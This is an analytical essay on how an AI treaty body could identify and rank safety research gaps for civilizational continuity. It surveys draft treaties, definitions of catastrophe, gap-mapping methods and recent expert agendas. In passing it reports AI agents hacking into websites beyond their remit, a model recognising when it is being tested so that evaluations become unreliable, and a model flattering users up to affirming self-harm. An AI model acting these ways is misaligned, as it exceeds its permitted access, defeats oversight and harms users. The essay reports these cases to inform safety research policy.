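# How a treaty body could identify and rank research priorities in AI safety for civilizational continuity

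## Why a treaty on AI risk would need a research agenda

A treaty on AI risk would be an agreement among states to prevent a catastrophe by limiting how companies and governments develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaigners have published several drafts. Each draft depends on scientific results that nobody has yet, such as a reliable way to tell a dangerous AI system from a harmless one. States that signed one would have to decide which missing results to pursue first, so they would need a research agenda, a list of questions that a funder or a scientific community intends to pursue. The agenda's working goal would be civilizational continuity, meaning that organized human society survives, keeps control of its future and can recover from setbacks.

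### Frontier AI and the science of its safety

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract, or acting as an "agent" that carries out a long chain of steps on a computer with little supervision. European Union (EU) law places extra duties on the developers of much the same group of systems because of their "systemic" risks. The Business Today article *EU's AI Act goes live* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences and loss of human control among these risks.

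Engineers train such a system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs score well. The trained system often works very well, but nobody can predict by reading the parameters what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances.

AI safety science is research on measuring, preventing and limiting harm from AI systems. Evaluation researchers test what a system can do and what it tends to do. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Others work on monitoring systems in use, or on societal resilience, which is the ability of hospitals, banks and power grids to withstand misuse and failure.

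Tests cannot yet guarantee that an AI system is safe. A test can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the ability is absent, because a better prompt, an added tool or further training may reveal it. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of good behaviour in real use, especially if the system can tell the two apart. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. OpenAI did not prevent the intrusions, even though it had fuller access to those agents than any outside inspector is likely to get.

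No one knows at what level of capability the worst dangers begin, either. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the building of superhuman AI, concludes that the driver should brake. But stopping would mean giving up benefits, and Scher grants that people may see a very large upside in AI. States therefore have good reason to fund research into where the worst dangers begin, whether or not they stop development.

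### What a treaty body does

A treaty body is an organ that a treaty sets up to carry out specified tasks. Large treaties often have several. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text from MIRI, provides for a typical set inside a new International Superintelligence Agency. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which decides policy and adopts the budget. An Executive Council of 15 states, five of them the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, approves inspections and oversees the staff. The staff form a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General.

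Organs like these could have three research tasks that are easy to confuse: assessing evidence, setting an agenda and allocating money. If a scientific committee reports that current tests often miss dangerous abilities, it is assessing what researchers know and how firmly they know it. If it adds that better tests should come ahead of cheaper ways to track chips, it is setting an agenda. To rank these projects, it needs evidence, a goal and a judgement about what research could achieve in the time available. When a council then pays three laboratories to build the tests, it is allocating money, and its members will want to know which countries the laboratories are in.

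An institution can do one of these tasks without the others. Business Today reports that the EU has convened a panel of 60 independent experts to evaluate model risks. This is assessment under EU legislation. The United Nations scientific panel on AI also does assessment, and no AI treaty created either panel.

### Three kinds of proposed treaty

The proposals below come from researchers and advocacy groups, and no government has adopted any of them. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists others, including licensing regimes and international research hubs.

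All three proposals set limits by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before they start it, but nobody can estimate in advance how dangerous the finished system will be. Two of the proposals set their main threshold at 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for AI work. At full speed, one such chip would take about 32 years to reach the threshold, and a thousand would take about 12 days.

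The simplest treaty design is a cap on the compute used to develop AI systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban systems whose development takes more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Compute is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes a less accurate one over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti therefore proposes that states review the cap at least once a year. To do that well, they would need measurements of algorithmic progress and of what systems just under the cap can do.

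Deciding when to lift the cap would be harder. States would negotiate the creation of an international agency to study how to control very powerful AI. The agency might lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely, but Miotti does not say what evidence would count. That question would belong near the top of the agency's list, and the agency should ideally answer it before pressure to lift the cap builds.

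A conditional treaty lets AI development continue above a threshold as long as it passes inspection. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, set out this design in its 2025 paper *International Agreements on AI Safety*. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models, would examine systems during development, with partial or full access to their inner workings. They might also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risk stays below a stated level. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

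The whole design depends on the quality of the tests. If a test misses a danger, a dangerous system gets official approval. False alarms stop useful work and erode support for the treaty. Safety cases that quantify risk are even further off. The Observatory cites nuclear power, where the US regulator's goal is to keep the frequency of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Reactor engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable inventory of parts with known failure rates. A conditional treaty would therefore create an urgent need for defensible ways to quantify AI risk. The Observatory also finds that researchers have so far done little work on a question outside the audits, which is whether defenders with well-aligned systems could stop an AI system that tries to take control.

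The most restrictive proposals would halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI's draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows when further progress would produce such a system, states would also ban the steps towards it. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, report runs above 10^22 in advance, move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared and monitored sites, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. The agency would still test permitted systems, mainly to learn whether its thresholds should change. Its most urgent research would be on verification, which means checking that parties keep their commitments, because owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor with enough assurance.

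The thresholds themselves are open research questions. In August 2025 Scher described a limit of eight H100-equivalents for chips outside monitored sites; the published draft has 16 and presents its numbers as best guesses that need further study. Miotti and MIRI's draft both use the figure of 10^24, but Miotti counts operations at 32-bit precision, while MIRI's draft uses either 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

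Neither draft treaty gives any organ the job of ranking safety research, and neither do the Observatory's main recommendations. Priorities would still emerge from how the research is run and funded. In MIRI's draft, the agency leads research on verifying how chips are used, but research on alignment and on what goes on inside a model depends on voluntary contributions, so the amount done would depend on donors' generosity and interests. Yet one of Scher's reasons for a halt is that working out how to develop AI safely may take a long time. A halt can do its immediate job without any progress on alignment, but the ban would then have to hold indefinitely. The draft allows a state to leave on 12 months' notice, though the others could still act against it if it went on to build superintelligence.

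If states left the choice of topics to the national funders and companies that already pay for safety research, the resulting priorities might not match those of a treaty. A company gains much more from learning whether its own model is safe to sell than from a method that lets a foreign rival's government check its data centres, or from evidence about how low a cap on its own business should be. The case for a treaty-level agenda is strongest for topics like the last two, which hardly anyone would study without a treaty.

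### What exists in December 2026

No treaty in force appears to task any body with ranking AI safety research. The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* presents it as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. The convention has not entered into force, so it does not yet fully bind anyone.

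The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The EU's was still the only ratification, and no other has been reported since. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, all three required member-state ratifications are still missing.

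The convention's entry into force would create a treaty body. Portfolio reports that its Conference of the Parties would interpret the convention, monitor its implementation and in time develop shared expectations, but would not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions. The body would deal with the effect of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which overlaps only partly with catastrophic risk. Until the convention enters into force, signatories have a lighter duty under the general law of treaties not to defeat its object and purpose. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", meaning a text that has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal.

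The European Parliament has also called for something stronger. In November 2026 it voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, asks for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution has not led to any negotiations.

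The United States and China have a dialogue on AI but no treaty. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communication about AI incidents and on regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, under the American name "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. An investor quoted by The Straits Times pointed out that the incident channel's usefulness depends on details that were still open in mid-November, such as what counts as an incident and who sits at each end.

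The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Disputes over advanced chips continue, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the next meeting will likely be at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Public reports of the talks so far mention no joint testing standard or shared list of research questions.

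A treaty between the two countries looks unlikely. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". However, the two countries could exchange testing practices without a treaty. Their officials would still have to choose which tests to compare first and which missing tests to ask researchers to develop.

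## What civilizational continuity means as a goal for research

Officials who must choose between missing tests first need to agree on what they want to protect. "Civilizational continuity" is one possible answer, but it has no settled definition and does not appear to be a standard term in the study of catastrophic risk. EIS Council's *Human Continuity* uses its title phrase to mean closing "resilience gaps" before a disaster makes institutions fall apart. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) come closer to the working goal in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they ask whether humans survive, keep enough capacity for a viable civilization, and keep meaningful influence over its direction. They mention "continuity" only to note that anyone who counts non-human successors as carrying on humanity's future would have to define the term.

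All three conditions of the working goal (survival, control and recovery) must hold. A treaty body could not calculate the overall probability simply by multiplying three separate estimates. Suppose experts give each condition a 90% chance of holding. Multiplying gives 73%, which is correct only if the three failures are independent. The true figure could be as low as 70%, if no two failures ever happen together, or as high as 90%, if they always do. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying, because their endpoints can overlap. Extinction, for instance, ends human control as well as human society.

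### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, so even an event that killed billions might not cause it. Existential catastrophe is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which covers any risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, collapse without recovery, and permanent dystopia.

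A future can be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense and still preserve continuity, or end continuity without being one. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", which means nearly the highest economic productivity and control over nature that are feasible. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would then count as a catastrophe, although such a society would meet all three conditions of continuity. Bostrom also uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a successor species could replace ours without an existential catastrophe. Continuity as defined here would end in that case, because it requires a human society.

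Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions of the term and leans towards an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Greaves suggests that "large" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. This definition is useful for philosophers, but states would struggle to apply it because they would first have to agree on what makes a future valuable.

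"Global catastrophe" usually refers to something less final. Cremer and Kemp report that definitions tend to set a minimum loss of life, such as 10% of the world's population. Baum (2018) instead describes an event that exceeds the resilience of global civilization, so the death toll alone does not determine whether an event qualifies.

Definitions of collapse vary as well. Researchers often mean a simplification of society in which hierarchies flatten or governments break up, but University College Cork's *What is societal collapse?* points out that this would include the end of the colonial empires, which most people welcome. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* requires a drastic fall in population or social complexity across nearly the whole world for an extended period. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* cites an investigation by Luisa Rodriguez suggesting that recovery from such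 a collapse is relatively likely as long as some people survive.

Sources differ on what survivors would have to recover. Future of Life Institute's *Existential Risk* requires a return to current standards of living, while Sienicki and Sienicki do not require survivors to recreate today's institutions or technologies. The less demanding standard suits a treaty better. States could name a few functions, such as feeding the population, preserving knowledge and making collective decisions, and ask whether survivors could restore them.

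### Three test cases

Suppose a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, while governments, farms and power grids keep working. This is a global catastrophe by the 10% standard, but it does not break continuity, because society survives, stays in control and can recover. Few people would accept a research agenda that ignored 800 million deaths, so a treaty body would need a separate goal of preventing mass death. Greaves describes a worse version in which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns. That version breaks continuity because institutions can neither keep going nor restart.

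A stable world dictatorship is harder to classify. Organized society survives, and because the dictator is human, humans still control their future in a narrow sense. But if control means that people in general have a realistic way to change their rulers and laws, continuity ends when they lose the last way to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar standard but leave open how widely a society must share influence. Negotiators would have to settle that, and autocratic governments would probably resist a strict answer.

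A dictatorship may become permanent without most people being able to tell. Greaves imagines a regime that powerful AI has made impossible to overthrow, although only the inner circle knows it. Everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. A treaty body that waited for proof of permanence would therefore act too late. The body would have to fund research on how AI could entrench a regime before that happened.

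Continuity can also fail without anyone dying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on human work. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI replaced most workers, that share would fall towards zero. People might still live well on dividends or state payments, but they would have less and less say in what the economy produced. Under the working definition, continuity would fail once people could no longer regain that influence, even if output were growing fast.

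In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that events would unfold this way. He argues that such scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out political mobilisation and conflict, which could slow or reverse it. This is a good objection to the forecast, but it doesn't change the definition. Researchers would need to study why people resist as well as why they delegate.

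### How the threshold of harm steers an agenda

Existing studies use much lower thresholds than a threat to civilization. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists whether solving a given research problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which rates risks rather than research topics, gives several examples of catastrophic harm: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

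| Standard | Threshold | Deaths as a share of about 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, O'Brien and colleagues | Over 100 deaths or $10 billion | 1 in 80 million |
| Catastrophic harm, MIT | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or civilization-scale intangible harm | 1 in 8,000 |
| Global catastrophe, in a common definition | 10% of the population | 1 in 10 |
| Human extinction | Everyone | All |
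| Loss of continuity | Permanent loss of organized society, control or the ability to recover | No fixed number |

The world has already survived losses above the numerical thresholds in both studies. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, and governments have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19. MIT reports that experts gave most of the listed risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but a catastrophe above these thresholds would not necessarily end civilization.

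A low threshold can change the ranking because all harms above it count equally, however severe. For example, one project might aim to prevent hospital software failures that could kill 200 people, and another to restart food production after a worldwide power failure. If the hospital failures are far more likely, an expert using the 100-death threshold could reasonably rate the hospital project higher. If the threshold were civilizational collapse, the same expert would rate the hospital project near zero, even though her factual beliefs were the same.

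O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any definition affects the result. They chose concrete numbers that experts from different backgrounds could use. This helps because specialists have seen accidents that kill 100 people, but nobody has seen a global civilization collapse. A treaty body that raised the threshold would get answers closer to its goal but supported by less evidence.

### The argument that the worst outcomes should dominate

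Some philosophers would raise the threshold all the way to existential catastrophe. Bostrom gives the classic argument, which has five premises:

1. Lives usually have positive value, this value adds up, and a life counts equally whether someone lives it now or in the distant future.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of lives. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length.
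3. An existential catastrophe would permanently destroy most of this value, whereas humanity can recover from lesser disasters.
4. People can reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe, at least slightly.
5. Anyone trying to benefit humanity as a whole should choose the option with the highest expected value.

If 10^16 lives are at stake, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) saves an expected 100 million lives. By this measure, a project that achieved such a reduction would be better than one certain to save a million people. Bostrom concludes that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this "maxipok" and offers it as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

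The premise about permanent loss draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because nearly all of human history could still lie ahead of the surviving 1%. He believed most people would consider the difference between peace and the first war larger.

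The premise about future lives is open to doubt. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, on which how good or bad something is depends on its effects on particular people. A treaty body could set future generations aside and still take extinction very seriously. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation. But reducing extinction risk would no longer outrank every other priority, since a vaccine certain to save 10 million people would rank higher than that reduction.

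*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a different argument against maxipok. It accepts that the long-term future matters enormously but denies that futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. In its main example, governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, governments should still form it. Drafters of a strict AI treaty face a similar choice, because the powers that prevent a catastrophe could become permanent.

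### Present harms and the case for resilience

Cremer and Kemp object to how the dominant approach defines existential risk. They think it builds in total utilitarianism (the aim of the greatest possible sum of well-being), enthusiasm for posthuman life, and an overriding duty to the far future. Few people hold all these beliefs. Even among philosophers, less than a quarter in one survey favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp also find the definitions too vague for repeatable risk assessment, since they do not specify how drastic or how certain the loss of potential must be.

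Cremer and Kemp's other main complaint is that researchers who ask whether a single hazard could kill everyone tend to favour speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, because AI scenarios are harder to rule out. Real disasters also depend on how vulnerable a society already is. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction.

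Continuity avoids part of this criticism because it requires neither technological maturity nor a vast future population. But its terms "control" and "recover" are as vague as "potential" until states define them.

Those who want research to prioritize present harms can also argue that progress on them is easier to measure. Fraud, invasions of privacy and discrimination by AI systems have victims today, so researchers can count cases and check whether a remedy works. No one could check whether a project had lowered the risk of collapse from 2% to 1.9%. An agenda devoted to extreme risks will also leave out these present harms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early agenda of that kind, acknowledges neglecting many non-existential safety and social issues. Even the term "AI safety" has no agreed scope. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that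 Wikipedia defines it as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, then singles out existential risk as a particular concern.

Present harms may also lead to extreme ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions could wear down society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Jedlička summarises a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic damage and other harms slowly converge until society collapses.

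Those who would put extreme risks first can reply that societies learn from ordinary harms and correct them, but get no second chance after an irreversible one. They can also argue that national courts and regulators can tackle discriminatory software without a treaty, while no state can protect itself alone from a dangerous system built abroad. The point about accumulation supports work only on harms that weaken institutions. An unfair hiring tool wrongs people even if it doesn't endanger civilization, and that is reason enough for a national funder to study it. These replies seem persuasive to me for a treaty body with a small budget.

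Research on resilience offers a partial way out of the dispute. According to the OECD's *Resilience strategies* (2019), resilience includes preparing for a shock, withstanding it, recovering and adapting. A hospital that can treat patients when its AI systems fail is better prepared for both an ordinary outage and a much larger disaster. Cremer and Kemp likewise want researchers to study lesser catastrophes to learn which weaknesses to fix. *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* finds that most research has concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens to survivors, which leaves room for more work on resilience.

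Resilience cannot be the whole agenda, however. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in this area than in its top-priority problems. Recovery plans are useless after extinction, and they do little for victims of discrimination. Robust food and power supplies might even help a world dictatorship last.

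## What counts as a gap in AI safety science

Once states agree on a goal, they have to turn it into questions that researchers can work on. The usual starting point is a list of research gaps. A research gap is a question that has no reliable answer, and whose answer would help someone reduce risk or make a decision. Nobody knows how many people asked a chatbot for a recipe yesterday, but that isn't a research gap because no safety decision depends on the number.

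Gaps also differ in what it takes to close them. If a company refuses to let outsiders examine its model, a treaty body can fund many studies of that model and still learn very little, so it would do better to bargain for access.

### Five kinds of gap

Evidence is missing when researchers know how to answer a question but have not collected enough data. For example, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but scientists poorly understand how large the danger is. Researchers can investigate this with an "uplift study", which compares volunteers who work on a task with an AI system to volunteers who work without one. No ethical study could have volunteers produce a working weapon, but larger and more realistic studies would narrow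 the gap.

A method is missing when nobody knows how to get the answer. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that 33 governments backed, found no practical way to quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems, even approximately. More testing does not solve this, because tests cannot rule out a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from a meeting that Singapore organised, gives GPT-4o as an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch how readily this model agreed with users, and it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

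A result is contested when studies exist but specialists disagree about what they show. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some developers already use it alongside their other alignment tests, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes it as unclear whether these techniques have practical advantages over simpler ones. Comparing the two kinds of technique on the same tasks would do more to settle this than developing another new one, especially if both sides agreed beforehand on what would count as success.

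Capacity is missing when a workable method exists but the people who should use it lack access, computing power or staff. Auditors outside the AI companies are often in this position. Engineers can build secure facilities where an auditor examines a model without being able to steal it, but few are in use. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack even the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries.

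Finally, some methods work but go unused. The 2026 Singapore Consensus judges that established methods could likely have prevented some recent incidents. One such method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The executive summary has "many" incidents instead of "some" and omits "likely", so the true share is uncertain. An unused method is a research gap only if an open question remains about its use. For example, researchers may know well enough how to monitor a chatbot for users in crisis but not know why a company failed to install the monitor. The Consensus lists the second kind of question as a priority, calling for research on the processes inside companies that lead to missing safeguards.

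A gap can change in kind, or reopen after researchers thought they had closed it. Alignment tests used to provide at least some evidence about how a model would behave. Then Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its test results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The gap is now one of method, because nobody has shown how to build tests that a capable model cannot recognise.

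### How researchers map gaps

The simplest map is a taxonomy, which divides a field into categories so that researchers can see which ones have few papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) sorts safety papers from companies and universities into eight categories. Company papers are mostly about alignment and testing, with few on risks that appear after deployment and hardly any on AI agents. The data end in March 2025, and a year later the Singapore meeting made agents its special topic, so the shortage of papers on agents had been a useful warning. But a taxonomy can reveal gaps only in the categories its designers thought of.

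An evidence map is a grid with questions down the side and types of study across the top. Researchers place every existing study in its cell and look for empty cells. Unlike a simple count, the grid shows when a topic has hundreds of papers that all use the same kind of evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives a sense of what such a grid would look like for AI safety. Of the safety papers in that study, 94% rely on automated metrics, meaning scores that software computes, so the column for automated tests would be crowded, and the columns for field studies and interviews would probably be thin. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

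*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) instead maps which words occur together in titles and abstracts. Frequent terms such as "robust", "control" and "explore" suggest that the research concentrates on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward while avoiding harmful actions. This technique is better at finding crowded areas than empty ones, because a question no one has written about does not appear in any title or abstract.

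The most common way to measure neglectedness, or how little research a topic already receives, is to count papers. Silva's study covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold in that time, while the total nearly tripled. Even so, only about one paper in sixteen was about safety in 2025.

| Study and sample | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
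|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, ten conferences, 2020 | about 35 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| Silva, ten conferences, 2025 | about 1,290 | 20,160 | 6.4% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | 438 | 3,140 | 14% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, companies, January 2020 to March 2025 | 255 | 1,272 | 20% |

These shares differ mainly because the two studies count different things. Silva had language models sort the papers using a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. Each paper could belong to only one class, and work on the reliability of narrower systems went into a different one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts "safety and reliability" together, and compares them only with other research on generative AI. A treaty body could therefore make safety look two or three times as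 neglected by its choice of definition. It should fix the definition first and keep it from year to year, so that the shares can at least be compared over time.

Funding would be a better measure than a paper count for a body that hands out money. A paper count gives a two-person study the same weight as a project that used millions of dollars' worth of computing, and it leaves out whatever companies do not publish. But good funding figures are harder to get, because someone would have to separate a company's safety spending from ordinary product development. The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

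A low count does not prove neglect, either. Researchers may have tried a topic and found it unpromising, may be working on it in secret, or may be publishing on it under another term. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study mention race, but the same ten conferences accepted 254 papers focused on race. Most of these (55%) appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. Silva argues that the safety field has defined itself so that racial harm counts as bias and never as catastrophe. The sorting method exaggerates the divide somewhat, because its definitions assign research on discrimination to ethics. But the concentration at ethics conferences does not depend on those definitions, so a treaty body that searched only for "AI safety" could pay for work that a neighbouring field has already done.

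### The United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report

Several expert groups have published lists of gaps. The United Nations panel of scientists, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The right-hand column below sorts these areas by the kinds of gap described above, but the panel itself does not classify them.

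| Area | What the panel cannot yet establish | Main kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to gains for the whole economy | Contested result: forecasts diverge with their assumptions |
| Jobs | What shape the effects on employment will take | Missing evidence |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How large the risk from non-state actors is, and when it could lead to a pandemic | Missing evidence |
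| Environment | Total use of energy, water and minerals | Missing method: no standard way to measure and report |
| Supply chain | Full effects, from mining to the disposal of hardware | Missing evidence |
| Governance | Whether existing rules and commitments work in practice | Missing evidence |
| Individuals and society | How personal use of AI adds up to social change over time | Missing evidence |

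None of the seven areas concerns keeping control of AI systems. Yet the panel warns in its summary that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and in a later chapter it calls them underdeveloped. Perhaps the panel offers the seven only as examples, or perhaps it left control out because it was looking for facts about the world that it could not establish, and control is mostly a problem of missing methods. Either way, a treaty body that copied this list would leave out one of the three conditions of continuity.

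The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel does not cover the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. A treaty that covered armed forces would need another source for those questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a narrower subject, the emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. It draws on evidence published before December 2025 and identifies gaps where uncertainty remains high. For some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, it finds the evidence now robust. Uncertainty can help locate gaps but is a poor guide to their importance, because experts can be very unsure about a question whose answer would hardly change a decision, or fairly sure about a danger that nobody knows how to prevent.

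Gaps in AI safety science can be slow to close. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* named three main gaps in training trustworthy models. Researchers did not know whether interpretability would become useful enough to guide training and testing, or whether "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, would make models trustworthy on hard problems. They also could not quantify unforeseen failures. Judging by the 2026 Singapore Consensus, all three gaps were still open eighteen months later. Scalable oversight had become more pressing, because developers now use AI systems to oversee their internal research, and nobody has confirmed that the overseeing systems are aligned.

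### The Singapore Consensus

The two Singapore reports come closest to a research agenda. Both began as a synthesis of earlier lists. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an eight-member planning committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other agendas and frameworks, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft on 26 April 2025.

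The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, aims to set out the points on which its contributors broadly agree. There were over 100 of them from 13 countries, including academics, officials and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Writers updated the earlier text and sent it to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, who commented in several rounds, in writing and in person, and met on 18–19 May 2026.

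It groups research into four areas, on the principle that several layers of protection are safer than one:

- Risk assessment develops ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is.
- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result.
- Control means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when it misbehaves.
- Societal resilience includes work on repairing software faster and on sharing reports of incidents.

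In 2025 there were only three areas, and resilience was a subsection of control. The contributors separated it because growing numbers of misuse cases and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Part of the change is a rearrangement of existing topics, such as research on tracking models and AI-generated content across the internet, which moved from control to resilience. But a separate heading can still matter, because funders often divide their budgets by heading.

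Other topics became less visible. Metrology, the science of measurement, had its own subsection in 2025 but not in 2026. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down, had a paragraph in the 2025 Singapore Consensus but has none in the 2026 chapter on control. A companion report on AI agents does include the related principle of "interruptibility". Nobody has solved either problem. A treaty body that revised its list every year should record why it dropped a topic, or later readers may assume the problem was solved.

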